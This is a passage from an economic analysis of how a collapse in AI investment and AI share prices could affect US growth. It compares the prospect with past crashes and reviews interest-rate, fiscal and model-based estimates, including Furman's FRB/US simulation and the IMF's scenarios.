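The losses also did little harm to banks. Asia Times explains that telecoms companies had borrowed mainly by selling bonds, while banks concentrated on housing and small businesses. Households had not taken on much more debt relative to their income during the 1990s, so they didn't have to spend years paying down debt.

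### How much damage the crash itself did

The 0.3% fall does not measure the effect of the crash, because terrorist attacks, interest-rate cuts and tax cuts affected the economy in the same year.

The recession was already six months old when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place, so they can't have started it. Employers had cut about 750,000 jobs by the end of August. They cut about a million more in the last four months of the year, and the attacks were partly responsible, especially for losses at airlines and hotels. But GDP grew in the fourth quarter, helped by carmakers' interest-free loans, and the S&P 500 was back at its pre-attack level within about a month.

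The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, which would have slowed the economy even without a crash. In 2001 it cut the rate to 3.5% before the September 11 attacks and to 1.75% by the end of the year. Cheaper mortgages supported home building and let many homeowners reduce their monthly payments.

The government also sent households about $38 billion in tax rebates that summer, up to $600 for a couple. The economists David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles found that people spent about two-thirds of the money within six months. That added roughly $25 billion of spending, or about 0.25% of a year's GDP.

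A better measure of the damage is how far output fell short of its likely path. GDP grew by 1.0% in 2001 and 1.7% in 2002. If it had grown by 3% in each year, GDP in 2002 would have been about 3% higher than it was.

Businesses invested less and households saved more, which accounts for much of this gap. Business investment was about 14% of GDP in 2000, so a 9% fall equaled about 1.3% of GDP, including some spending on imports. According to Truthdig, households saved 6.5% of their after-tax income in 1998, 4.3% in 2000 and 5.6% in 2002. The increase after 2000 reduced spending by about 1% of GDP.

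That is close to what we would expect from the wealth effect. The stock market lost 26% of its value between late 2000 and late 2001, according to Econbrowser. If each 10% fall reduced consumption by 0.7%, as Chinn's estimate for 2000 implies, consumption would have dropped by about 1.8%, or 1.2% of GDP.

The crash caused only part of the gap. The economy had been growing faster than it could sustain, and companies had bought many computers early to avoid software failures at the start of 2000. But the gap would have been wider without the rate cuts and rebates. A reasonable estimate of the crash's effect is 2% to 3% of GDP, which is serious damage on the scale used here, even though GDP itself hardly fell.

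### Why jobs took four years to return

Employers cut about 2.7 million jobs, or 2% of the total, and most of the cuts after 2001 came while GDP was growing. According to Truthdig, the US had not gone so long without job growth since the Great Depression.

Business investment kept falling for more than a year after the Federal Reserve had made most of its interest rate cuts, partly because companies already had more equipment than they needed. A lower rate makes a new server cheaper to finance, but a company with idle servers still has no use for it. In *Warning*, Krugman concludes from this period that the Federal Reserve can't rescue the AI industry either.

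Companies also learned to produce more with fewer people. Output per hour grew by about 4% a year in 2002 and 2003. If output grows by 2% and output per hour by 4%, employers need about 2% fewer hours of work.

Nearly all of the net job losses were in factories, and the crash was only part of the cause. Imports from China grew quickly after it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and many of the factories that closed had nothing to do with the internet.

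### Two crashes without a recession

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by 20.5%, which is still its largest one-day percentage fall. By early December it was 34% below its August peak. Yet the economy grew faster in 1988 than in 1987, and unemployment fell.

Share prices had risen by almost 40% in the first eight months of 1987, so the crash only took them back to roughly where they had started the year. Few households would have had time to get used to their extra wealth. The Federal Reserve quickly cut interest rates and encouraged banks to keep lending to stockbrokers. Automatic selling by large investors caused part of the crash, so prices did not fall mainly because investors expected companies to earn less.

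In 2022 share prices fell because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to reduce inflation. US households lost roughly $10 trillion on their shares, the same dollar amount as in the smaller case. At 2.7 cents per dollar lost, this should have reduced their yearly spending by $270 billion, or about 1% of GDP at the time, but their spending rose.

This shows that a strong economy can absorb a loss of this size. It does not prove that the wealth effect had disappeared, because households still had a lot of money saved from the pandemic, employers were hiring rapidly, and spending might have risen faster without the losses. Employers are hiring much less now, and households are saving little.

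Meta's experience shows that a company's investment need not fall when its share price does. Its shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, but it increased its capital expenditure from $19 billion in 2021 to $32 billion in 2022. It could do this because its advertising business still made plenty of money. After shareholders complained, Meta laid off 11,000 people and, the next year, cut capital expenditure by about 12%.

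Neither crash was the kind of collapse this report considers. Companies did not abandon a large building programme after either one, and the S&P 500 regained its old peak within about two years each time.

### The crisis of 2007–2009

The S&P 500 lost 57% of its value in the 2007–09 financial crisis, only a little more than after the dotcom boom, but GDP fell more than ten times as far. The main difference was mortgage debt.

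Suppose a family buys a $200,000 house with $20,000 of its own money and a $180,000 mortgage. If the price falls by 20%, to $160,000, the family loses all the money it put in and owes $20,000 more than the house would sell for. It can't easily move or borrow, and it may spend less for years to repay the loan. A family that loses $40,000 on shares it bought with its own money is also poorer, but has no extra debt to repay.

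In the housing crash of the late 2000s, house prices fell by more than a quarter across the country. Unlike shares, houses were the main asset of many families with little other wealth, and these families cut their spending more than richer ones did for each dollar they lost. Home building fell by more than half, which put many builders out of work. Banks that had lost money on mortgages cut lending to other customers. Employment did not regain its peak until 2014.

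An AI collapse would resemble this crisis only if it caused large losses at banks or a fall in house prices. Most AI shareholders did not borrow to buy their shares.

### Britain's railway boom

A building programme can continue for years after share prices start to fall, as it did in Britain's railway boom. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and August 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Spending on railway construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at about 7% of national income. That is nearly three times the share of national income that US companies now spend on data centres.

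Construction continued because investors had promised to pay for it. They usually bought a share with a deposit of about 10% of its price, and the company could later demand the rest. An investor who had put down £10 on a £100 share still owed £90 after its price collapsed, and had to spend less or sell other investments to raise the money. AI companies' contracts for chips and buildings could also delay a fall in investment, though the companies owe that money, not the households that own their shares.

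Railway companies' demands for cash contributed to a financial crisis in October 1847, when the government had to let the Bank of England break its legal limit on issuing banknotes. Poor harvests also contributed, because Britain had to pay for imported grain in gold. The number of people building railways fell from about 250,000 in 1847 to about 60,000 in 1850. Records from the time are too poor to show how much of this loss other industries made up.

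Britain kept the railways, and the network was about three times as long in 1850 as in 1843. According to Asia Times, the American railways built in the boom that ended in the crash of 1873 and the fibre-optic cables laid in the 1990s also remained. People eventually used all of them. AI data centres may leave less of lasting value, because the buildings can last for decades but the chips inside lose most of their value within a few years.

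### Bubbles in 17 countries since 1870

We can't tell from a handful of crashes whether debt explains the differences between them. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor therefore collected yearly figures on share prices, house prices, bank loans and GDP in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013 for *Leveraged bubbles* (2015).

A rise in share or house prices counted as a bubble if prices, adjusted for inflation, rose unusually far above their long-run trend in that country and then fell by more than about 15% within three years. By this definition, there were 98 bubbles in shares and 41 in housing, including those in US shares in 1998–2000 and US housing in 2005–2007.

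The three economists next measured how much GDP per person had changed one to five years after each recession began. They compared recessions that followed a bubble with those that did not, and divided the bubbles by whether bank lending had grown faster or slower than that country's average during the preceding boom. They also allowed for differences in growth, investment, inflation, interest rates and trade at the start of each recession.

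The table shows the average change in GDP per person five years after a recession began.

| Before the recession | 1870–2013, without the world wars | After the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | +7.1% | +8.2% |
| Share bubble, slow credit growth | +4.7% | +7.3% |
| Share bubble, rapid credit growth | +3.4% | +6.6% |
| Housing bubble, slow credit growth | +3.1% | +3.9% |
| Housing bubble, rapid credit growth | −1.5% | +0.6% |

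Rapid credit growth made the outcome worse for both kinds of bubble, but much worse for housing. Over the whole period, it was associated with a further loss of 4.5 percentage points of GDP per person after a housing bubble and 1.3 points after a share bubble. Since the Second World War, the extra loss after a share bubble has been only 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), by the same economists, left out 2007 and later years and found no statistically significant difference between share bubbles with rapid and slow credit growth.

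Post-war share bubbles did more harm early on. In the second year after the recession began, GDP per person was lower than in an ordinary recession, by 1.6% if credit had grown slowly and by 2.4% if it had grown rapidly. These estimates are imprecise but similar in size to the damage after the dotcom crash.

Share bubbles were also less likely than housing bubbles to end in a financial crisis. Jordà and colleagues classify seven (19%) of the 37 post-war recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone as financial crises, compared with 14 (56%) of the 25 that followed a housing bubble, with or without one in shares.

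The study starts from recessions, so it leaves out crashes like that of 1987, which no recession followed. It can therefore help to predict how bad a recession would be after a crash in AI shares, but not how likely the crash is to cause one. Jordà and colleagues also caution that share prices may fall because investors see a recession coming.

The other limit is that the study counts only bank loans as credit. Asia Times points out that it leaves out bonds, which were the telecoms companies' main source of debt. The study would also miss private credit funds' lending to AI companies, except where banks had lent to the funds.

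### Krugman's argument for a recession

In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) wrote on 8 November that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession". He thinks the recession would probably be worse than the one after the 1990s dotcom boom, although he calls its depth highly uncertain. Even if the recession were short and shallow, he expects a "painfully slow" recovery, with high unemployment for several years and too weak a response from policymakers.

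Krugman's argument assumes that AI is a bubble, which he does not claim to know. In a conversation with Bernstein and Furman a few days later, he compared AI with the dotcom boom, when the technology was important but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. But he sees no popular enthusiasm for AI shares like that of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sport. Bernstein added that companies now borrow much more than in 2025, when he first suspected a bubble.

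The slow recovery is the best-supported part of Krugman's forecast. Employment took four years to recover after 2001 and more than six after 2008. Past crashes give less support to his claim that a recession is almost certain, since those of 1987 and 2022 did not cause one.

### Can a fall in investment cause a recession by itself?

A common reply to Krugman is that cuts in business investment have seldom caused a recession on their own. The economist Edward Leamer found that eight of the ten US recessions between the Second World War and 2007 followed trouble in home building. Companies usually cut investment after their sales have started to fall, which deepens a recession but doesn't start it.

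When oil prices collapsed after mid-2014, oil companies cut their spending on US wells by more than half within two years. Oil-producing regions suffered, but national GDP kept growing, partly because drivers paid less for petrol.

Leamer's two exceptions were the recessions of 1953, when the government cut military spending after the Korean War, and 2001. The dotcom bust is therefore the main evidence against the reply. But share prices also halved in that bust, and the Federal Reserve had recently raised interest rates, so the fall in investment was not the only cause of the 2001 recession. An AI collapse would also combine losses on shares with lower investment, so the reply addresses only part of Krugman's argument.

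Caldwell thinks an AI spending crunch is unlikely to cause a recession, and that the worst outcome would be something like 2001. Forecasters surveyed by The Wall Street Journal in October put the chance of a recession within a year at 24%, which Caldwell considers low for such surveys. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics estimates that a pullback in AI investment would reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes. His colleague Stephen Brown treats lower household spending after a fall in share prices as a separate risk.

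### What is different this time

The direct loss from lower investment would probably be smaller than after 2000. Shearing notes that American factories made more of the equipment in the dotcom boom, whereas companies now import most of their servers. When companies stopped ordering equipment in 2001, more of the lost sales and jobs were therefore in the United States.

Established companies also pay for a larger share of investment today than they did in the dot-com boom. In 2001, an internet startup that could not sell shares often had to close. Today, the companies that depend this heavily on outside money are mainly AI developers and neoclouds.

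Households, however, have more to lose than in 2000, because they own far more shares relative to their spending. In spring 2025, Truthdig argued that a crash would do less harm than in 2001 because people had not raised their spending as they did in the 1990s. That argument has since become weaker, because households were saving less of their income in autumn 2026 than in 2000 and would have to cut spending further to rebuild their savings to a given level.

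Share prices may have less far to fall than in 2000. The S&P 500 traded at about 25 times expected yearly earnings in March 2000, compared with 18.7 times in October 2026. With unchanged earnings forecasts, a drop to 15 times expected earnings would cut prices by 40% from the 2000 level but by only 20% from the 2026 level. If analysts also cut their forecasts by a quarter because AI investment had stopped, the fall from the 2026 level would also be 40%.

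## What could offset the losses, and what limits it

Home builders, businesses that use AI, the Federal Reserve and the government could each help replace part of the spending that a collapse removed. The Fed cut interest rates sharply after the dotcom crash, but it has less room to do so this time. Inflation was 3.8% in October 2026, and investors expect the Fed to raise rates on 9 December.

### Investment that AI has displaced

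Data centres compete with other projects for loans, electricity and builders. Economists call this crowding out, where one group's spending pushes up prices and interest rates until others spend less. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that the AI boom is the main cause of the recent rise in long-term interest rates. AI companies keep borrowing anyway, partly because their chips wear out or go out of date so quickly that interest is a small part of the chips' cost.

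A rise in interest rates increases the payments on a mortgage much more than the payments on a short loan for chips. The usual mortgage rate rose from about 6% before the Iran war to almost 7.3% by early October, according to Krugman (2026) in *Who Dropped the Bonds?*. That rise adds $431 a month, or 14%, to the payments on a $500,000 mortgage. The same rise would add less than 3% to the payments on a four-year loan for chips.

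Investment outside AI has shrunk during the boom. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory building fell by 22%. In the second quarter, home building was 18% below its 2021 peak, according to Ma (2026), *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*.

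The drop from 16.8% to 16.1% is worth about $230 billion a year. If all of that investment came back, it would more than replace the $105 billion to $210 billion of US output lost by halving data-centre investment. Construction is especially helpful because only about 10% of the spending goes on imports. Replacing $105 billion of lost output would take about $117 billion of extra construction, or roughly a tenth of what Americans spend on home building in a year.

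Investment outside AI is unlikely to recover fully, because AI caused only part of its fall. Factory building had soared a few years earlier, when the government subsidised new chip and battery plants, and was bound to drop once companies finished them. Many offices are half empty because people work from home. Still, there is more displaced investment to recover than there was in 2001. Krugman finds that other investment rose during the 1990s technology boom, when money from abroad paid for much of the extra spending.

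Home builders could respond fastest to lower interest rates. When mortgage rates rose from about 3% to 7% in 2022, builders were starting roughly a third fewer single-family houses by year-end. A fall in rates could increase building about as quickly, and most houses take less than a year to finish. Factories usually take two years or more, and a company that is losing customers has little reason to build one.

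Electricity bills might not fall much. In *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, Ma (2025) reports the economist Neil Dutta's warning that data centres were pushing up bills in parts of the Midwest and Southeast, as power companies raised prices to pay for a bigger grid. If a power company builds a $1 billion line for data centres that never open, it still has to recover the money. Its other customers may have to pay, unless the data centres' owners signed contracts making them liable.

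Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, objects to calculations that subtract data centres from GDP and assume that nothing else would change. The objection is fair, but other businesses would have to want the workers and materials that AI no longer uses. Krugman stresses that AI crowds out other investment only when the economy is near full employment. If shareholders had just lost $20 trillion, fewer people would buy new houses even at lower mortgage rates. The investment that AI had crowded out could therefore make up for much of a fall in data-centre building, but much less of a fall in household spending.

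### Why the cause of a collapse matters

If AI shares collapsed, businesses could keep using existing models and data centres. How much they gained would depend on why the shares had fallen.

Competition could make AI so cheap that developers earn little from it. Furman pointed out in the November conversation with Krugman that users can easily switch from one chatbot to another, and that older models are good enough for most purposes. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute says that AI could greatly raise productivity (output per hour of work) without producing profits. He thinks that would be very good for most people in the long run.

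Investors had a brief scare of this kind in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and DeepSeek charged about $2 for output that cost $60 from OpenAI. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and it lost about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. The Nasdaq fell by 3.1%, but the Dow rose, and so did shares in some companies that could benefit from cheaper AI, such as the software company Salesforce.

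The hyperscalers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not cut back. By August 2025, according to Ma, they were on course to spend $400 billion that year, far more than in 2024. Nvidia's shares were back to their old price by June. The episode shows that cheap AI can hurt some shares and help others, but it was too short to show what a lasting loss would do to the economy.

Lower AI prices could save users more than shareholders cut from their spending. If competition halves OpenAI's prices and people use its products as much as before, its customers save $25 billion a year. If investors still value the company at 25 times its revenue, its shareholders lose $625 billion. If they spend 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar lost, their spending falls by about $17 billion a year. But some of the customers are abroad, businesses may save the money instead of spending it, and shareholders in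 chipmakers would probably lose too.

AI could also prove less useful than investors hope, and so benefit users much less. According to Ma, Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years, even though she thinks AI investment will fall in 2028. Over five years, that would make output about 5% higher than otherwise. If the gain never came, the eventual loss would be larger than the loss of household spending in the larger case. But this would be lost future growth, so GDP would not have to fall below today's level.

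Estimates of this gain differ widely. Bivens cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.15% a year and Goldman Sachs's estimate of about 1%, which excludes what other technologies would have contributed. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, because AI models have become much more capable since he published it in 2024.

Higher productivity wouldn't prevent a recession, because it lets companies produce more, and in a collapse their problem would be a lack of customers. In the first year or two, it would help mainly by holding down costs, which would lower inflation and make it easier for the Federal Reserve to cut rates.

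Rising interest rates could cause a collapse even if AI worked as well as investors hoped. The company in the earlier valuation example was worth $333 billion when investors wanted a return of 8% a year. If they wanted 9%, it would be worth $10 billion ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $250 billion, 25% less. Businesses would still get the benefits of AI, but home builders would face the same high rates, so other investment would not recover until rates came down.

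Candidates who promised to curb data centres did well in the November elections, according to 财联社. If many states banned new ones, chipmakers and construction companies would lose business, while companies that already owned data centres could charge more because computing power would be scarce. Interest rates and electricity prices would ease, but AI would become more expensive to use. Companies might also build abroad, in which case the United States would lose the construction work, the part of the spending that adds most to its GDP.

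The present sell-off has several causes. Anthropic rose on 4 December despite the bad news about OpenAI, which looks more like investors choosing between developers than losing faith in AI, though one day's prices are weak evidence. Doubts about Nvidia's accounts and the likely rise in interest rates have also lowered prices.

### Interest-rate cuts

The Federal Reserve sets the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. When it cuts this rate, banks can charge less for car loans, mortgages and business loans. Lower rates also support share prices, and they tend to weaken the dollar, which makes US exports cheaper for foreign buyers.

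When interest rates fall, homeowners with higher-rate mortgages can refinance. A family that owes $400,000 over 30 years saves about $260 a month if its rate falls from 7% to 6%. Bivens expects refinancing to make rate cuts somewhat more effective than they were in the 2010s. But many owners still have mortgages from 2020 and 2021 at around 3%, so they would gain nothing by refinancing.

The Fed is currently raising interest rates, not cutting them. It raised its rate in September to between 3.75% and 4%, the first increase in three years, and held it there in October. Inflation has been above the Fed's 2% target for almost six years, according to Gulf News' *Inflation bites*, which attributes the latest rise to the war with Iran, tariffs and the AI boom. Excluding food and energy, prices rose 3.3% in the year to October, according to EconoTimes' *December Fed Hike Contract Reaches 95% Implied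 Probability* (2026). RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) predicts an increase to between 4% and 4.25% on 9 December, and at least one more in 2027.

A collapse would lower inflation, but probably not by much. Households would buy less, so shops would find it harder to raise prices. Most estimates from recent decades imply that an extra percentage point of unemployment lowers inflation by between 0.1 and 0.5 points after about a year. In the larger case, unemployment rises by about 1.1 points, which would lower inflation from 3.8% to between 3.2% and 3.7%. After 2008, unemployment rose by more than five points, and inflation excluding food and energy fell by only about one point.

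Prices that AI has pushed up could fall faster. Krugman mentions the soaring price of memory chips, which has raised costs for makers of cars and personal computers. Inflation could also drop for reasons unrelated to AI. Petrol prices have begun to fall, and a tariff raises prices when it takes effect but not every year after that.

The Fed doesn't have to wait until inflation reaches 2%, because Congress has also told it to keep employment high. A common guide to how central banks weigh the two aims is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. It implies that:

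cut in interest rate = 1.5 × fall in inflation + 0.5 × percentage fall in output

The table applies this rule to the two cases. It assumes that households cut spending by 2.7 cents per dollar of lost wealth, that imports make up 75% of the lost data-centre investment, and that an extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by about 0.3 points. The starting point is RSM's model-based estimate that the Fed's rate should be about 4.4% to 4.9%, which is half a point to a full point higher than it is now.

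| | Smaller case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Fall in inflation | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |
| Cut that the rule implies | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Resulting interest rate | 3.7% to 4.2% | 3.0% to 3.5% |

In the smaller case, the Fed would end up with a rate close to today's, so it would help mostly by cancelling planned increases. RSM says more increases will be needed unless financial conditions tighten significantly, and a collapse in share prices would tighten them. In the larger case, the Fed would cut by about half a point to a full point, compared with 4.75 points after the dotcom crash.

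The Fed could cut rates further than the rule implies if it feared a financial crisis. Between September 2007 and April 2008 it cut its rate from 5.25% to 2%, even though consumer prices were rising by about 4% a year. But most of that inflation came from food and energy, and the Fed had not just missed its target for six years, as it has now. Some Fed officials now want to raise rates faster. One of them, Christopher Waller, said in November that the December increase might need to be half a point.

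If lenders stopped lending, the Fed could also lend to markets directly, as it did in 2008. Bivens praises those programmes for providing cash widely without rescuing particular companies. High inflation is less of an obstacle to such programmes than to rate cuts, because the programmes aim to keep normal lending going and can end when the panic does.

Fed rate cuts may also fail to lower mortgage rates, which follow the yield on ten-year government bonds more closely than the Fed's own rate. That yield, the return an investor gets by buying a bond at its current price, is now about 5%. Investors who expect high inflation or heavy government borrowing may demand a high yield whatever the Fed does. Between September 2024 and January 2025, the Fed cut its rate by a full point, but the ten-year yield rose by about a point and mortgages became more expensive.

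A collapse would probably lower bond yields, because AI companies would borrow less and frightened investors usually move money from shares into government bonds. If Krugman is right that AI is the main reason yields are high, the end of the boom would bring them down without any action by the Fed. If war, tariffs and government borrowing matter more, yields would stay high and the Fed's interest-rate cuts would do less to offset the losses.

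### Government spending

When people lose work, some government support reaches them quickly because Congress does not have to vote for it. They can claim unemployment benefits, and those with low incomes may qualify for food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. They also pay less tax.

Unemployment benefits would replace little of the lost spending. In the larger case, about 1.9 million people lose their jobs. If all of them received $480 a week, roughly the average benefit, for six months, the total would be about $24 billion, or 0.07% of GDP, compared with a $540 billion fall in household spending. Lower taxes would add more, but much of that money would go to people who owed less because they had sold fewer shares at a profit, and they would probably save a large part of it.

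Bivens calls this automatic support too weak. He adds that the cuts to food aid and Medicaid in the 2025 tax law would weaken it further if a recession came in 2027.

Congress could also approve new spending. Bivens would raise unemployment benefits, food aid and the tax credit for parents, because people with low and middle incomes spend more of any extra dollar. He would not send cheques to everyone again, because he considers that expensive for what it achieves. If people spent two-thirds of the money they received, as they did with the 2001 tax rebates, the government would need to pay out about $810 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, to replace $540 billion of household spending.

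Political disagreement may prevent the government from offsetting the losses. Krugman predicts that the White House and Congress would not agree on any response if a bust came within two years, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026). Furman is less sure. He says President Trump acted aggressively during the pandemic and might want to sign stimulus cheques.

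Federal debt has also passed 100% of GDP, according to 财联社, compared with about 35% before the 2008 financial crisis. These figures exclude what the government owes to its own trust funds, such as Social Security. *America's capital crunch* (Basu, 2026) puts the debt held by outside investors at about $32 trillion and this year's deficit at roughly $2.1 trillion. The deficit is a little over 6% of GDP, about twice what Jared Bernstein thinks it should be with unemployment this low.

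Those who think the debt limits what the government can do worry about how investors would react to more borrowing. By Basu's figures, the Treasury had to replace $9.7 trillion of maturing debt in the 2026 budget year. Refinancing the same amount at an interest rate one percentage point higher would add $97 billion a year in interest. 财联社 warns that yields might therefore stay high in a downturn, which would also weaken the effect of the Fed's rate cuts. Britain faced a similar reaction in 2022, when its government announced large tax cuts during high inflation. Yields jumped within days, and the government soon dropped most of the plan.

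The standard Keynesian reply is that a slump is the right time for a government to borrow. Households and companies are borrowing less, so the government can borrow idle savings without pushing up interest rates. Bernstein estimates that AI companies may borrow between $600 billion and $1 trillion this year. If a collapse halved that, it would free $300 billion to $500 billion for other borrowers. Krugman argues that more government spending can even increase private investment, because companies invest more when they have more customers.

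Keynesians also point out that a single stimulus adds little to a debt this large. The debt's size relative to GDP changes each year roughly as follows:

change in debt ratio = deficit before interest + (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio

A one-off stimulus of 2.5% of GDP would raise the debt from 100% to about 102.5% of GDP, and at an interest rate of 4% the added debt would cost 0.1% of GDP a year. A long slump could do more harm. If growth including inflation fell from 6% (its rate in the third quarter) to 3%, each year of slower growth would leave the debt ratio about three points higher than if growth had stayed at 6%, even before counting lost tax revenue. Bivens blames the weak recovery of the 2010s more on governments that cut spending too soon than on the financial crisis itself.

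A sudden refusal to lend to the US government also seems unlikely. Krugman (2026), in *Jared Bernstein on Debt*, asks what investors would buy if they sold their government bonds, since no other market is as large and safe. The United States also borrows in its own currency, unlike Greece during its debt crisis. Bernstein, who has grown more worried about the debt, expects a "slow burn" of higher interest rates rather than a sudden crisis.

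The Keynesian reply is convincing for a deep slump with low inflation, like the one after 2008, but weaker for a mild slump that starts with inflation near 4%. If Congress sent out $810 billion while prices were still rising quickly, the Fed might keep interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which would reduce home building and offset part of the increase in consumer spending. High debt would make a stimulus more expensive, but inflation and disagreement in Washington are more likely than debt to prevent one or keep it small.

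## What estimates for the whole economy say, and why they differ

Economists who model the whole economy expect a collapse to slow US growth, but most do not expect a recession. They estimate the lost output at about 0.3% to 1.8% of GDP. The estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about how far share prices would fall and how much households would cut their spending. All the models represent a panic among lenders poorly, and such a panic could make the damage much larger.

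### What a whole-economy model adds

Adding up the losses in each channel gives only the first round of effects. A whole-economy model uses equations to link spending, jobs, prices and interest rates, so an economist can change one and see how the others respond.

Suppose a restaurant loses $1 of sales, and its staff and owners lose $1 of income. They pay 25 cents less tax and cut their own spending by half of the other 75 cents. About a tenth of that cut falls on imports, so US businesses lose another 34 cents of sales. People who work at those businesses then cut back in the same way, and so on. Adding up all the rounds gives:

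total loss of output = first loss ÷ (1 − 0.34) ≈ 1.5 × first loss

Economists call the 1.5 a multiplier. Its true size is uncertain because it depends on how much people save and how worried they are about their jobs.

The Federal Reserve would also react, and most models represent its response with something like the Taylor rule. Furman used an inertial rule, in which the Fed moves gradually. In the usual version, the Fed closes 15% of the gap between its current interest rate and the rate that economic conditions warrant each quarter. If conditions warranted a cut of one percentage point, the Fed would have made about half of it after a year and almost three-quarters after two. Home builders and other borrowers would then need more time to respond.

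Models also spread losses over time. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2.3% a year, a 2% loss of output within one year would cut that year's growth to 0.3%. The same loss spread evenly over two years would cut growth to about 1.3% in each year.

### Furman's simulation

In a simulation published on 9 November 2026, Furman estimated how different the economy is today because of the AI boom. He ran it on FRB/US, the large statistical model that the Fed's staff have used since 1996 for forecasts and policy analysis. The model has 284 equations, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data, and its code is public.

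Furman started with the amount by which spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed 75% of it went on imports, then added the rise in AI share prices. People in the simulation base their expectations on patterns in past data, not on what they think AI will eventually be able to do. He left out any productivity gains from AI.

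| What the simulation includes | Date | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre boom alone | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data-centre boom and AI share gains | Third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data-centre boom levels off at 1.6% of GDP | End of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data-centre boom keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year | End of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

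Imports are the main reason the building boom has added so little to GDP. The economy was also already near full employment, with inflation above the Fed's target. In those conditions the simulated Fed raises interest rates, which reduces home building and offsets part of the boom.

In the equations, a fall has about the same size of effect as a rise, in the opposite direction. If the building boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, so an economy that would have grown by 2.3% a year would grow by about 1.8% and then 2%. The combined loss of 0.75% is slightly more than the 0.6% that the boom has added so far, probably because the boom's effects were still building up.

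Furman leaves open whether a bust would mirror the boom. He sees the main risk in the stock market. If its gains vanished, they "could take much of that growth with them."

There are good reasons to doubt that the effects of falling share prices would mirror those of rising ones. Falling prices can bankrupt lenders. Prices could also drop within weeks, after taking almost four years to climb following ChatGPT's launch. And with inflation at 3.8% when a bust began, the Fed might be slower to cut rates than it was to raise them.

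An economy after a bust also differs from one that never had a boom, because it has unpaid debts, half-finished buildings and households used to being richer. The same caution applies to a study by University of Hawaii economists. It concluded in October that without the boom the country would be growing more slowly but would not be in recession, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026).

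In Furman's simulation, share prices add surprisingly little to GDP, about 0.3% or $100 billion a year. If households spend 2.7 cents of each dollar they gain, a gain of only $3.7 trillion would produce that much spending, yet Nvidia alone lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value between 6 October and 20 November. The simulated Fed probably offset much of the extra spending by raising rates, and households may not have spent most of their gains yet. Furman's reversal reduces household spending far less than the larger of the two cases used here.

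### The IMF's scenario

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published several risk scenarios in October 2026. In the worst one for AI, investors lose confidence because the technology disappoints or AI companies earn much less than expected. US investment drops, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. The IMF stresses that this is not a forecast and gives no probability for it.

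US output would be 1.8% lower by 2028 and world output 1.1% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026), a Chinese newswire report. The United States produces about 15% of world output on the IMF's usual weights, so output in the rest of the world would be about 1% lower. Foreigners would then buy fewer American goods, which the two test cases leave out. If they bought 2% less, US GDP would fall by about 0.2%.

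The two reports do not quite agree. 凤凰网 says world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 points lower, which would put world output at least 1.3% lower that year unless earlier growth had been faster than forecast. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) presents its scenarios as changes in the level of GDP, so the 1.8% is most likely how far US output would be below forecast in 2028.

That forecast has the US economy growing by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If growth would also have been 2.3% in 2028, and the loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, the economy would grow by about 1.4% in each of those years. The forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so the loss would be larger than 1.8% compared with a boom that continued at full speed.

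### Oxford Economics' scenario and what happened in 2026

In October 2025 Adam Slater, lead economist at Oxford Economics, modelled a downturn in which technology investment slowed and share prices fell at the same time. US growth would drop to 0.8% in 2026, which he called "flirting with recession" (Pringle, 2025, *America is ‘flirting with recession’ if tech investment slows*). Slater thought a fall of about 25% in technology shares was plausible, based on an average of several benchmarks, including the 35% fall that would return valuations to their ten-year average.

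He also modelled a wider crash, in which foreign share prices fall about as much as they did in 2002. World growth would then be 1.7% in 2026, compared with 2% in the milder version and 2.5% with no downturn. Mexico, Canada, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia would each lose at least 1.5% of GDP by 2027.

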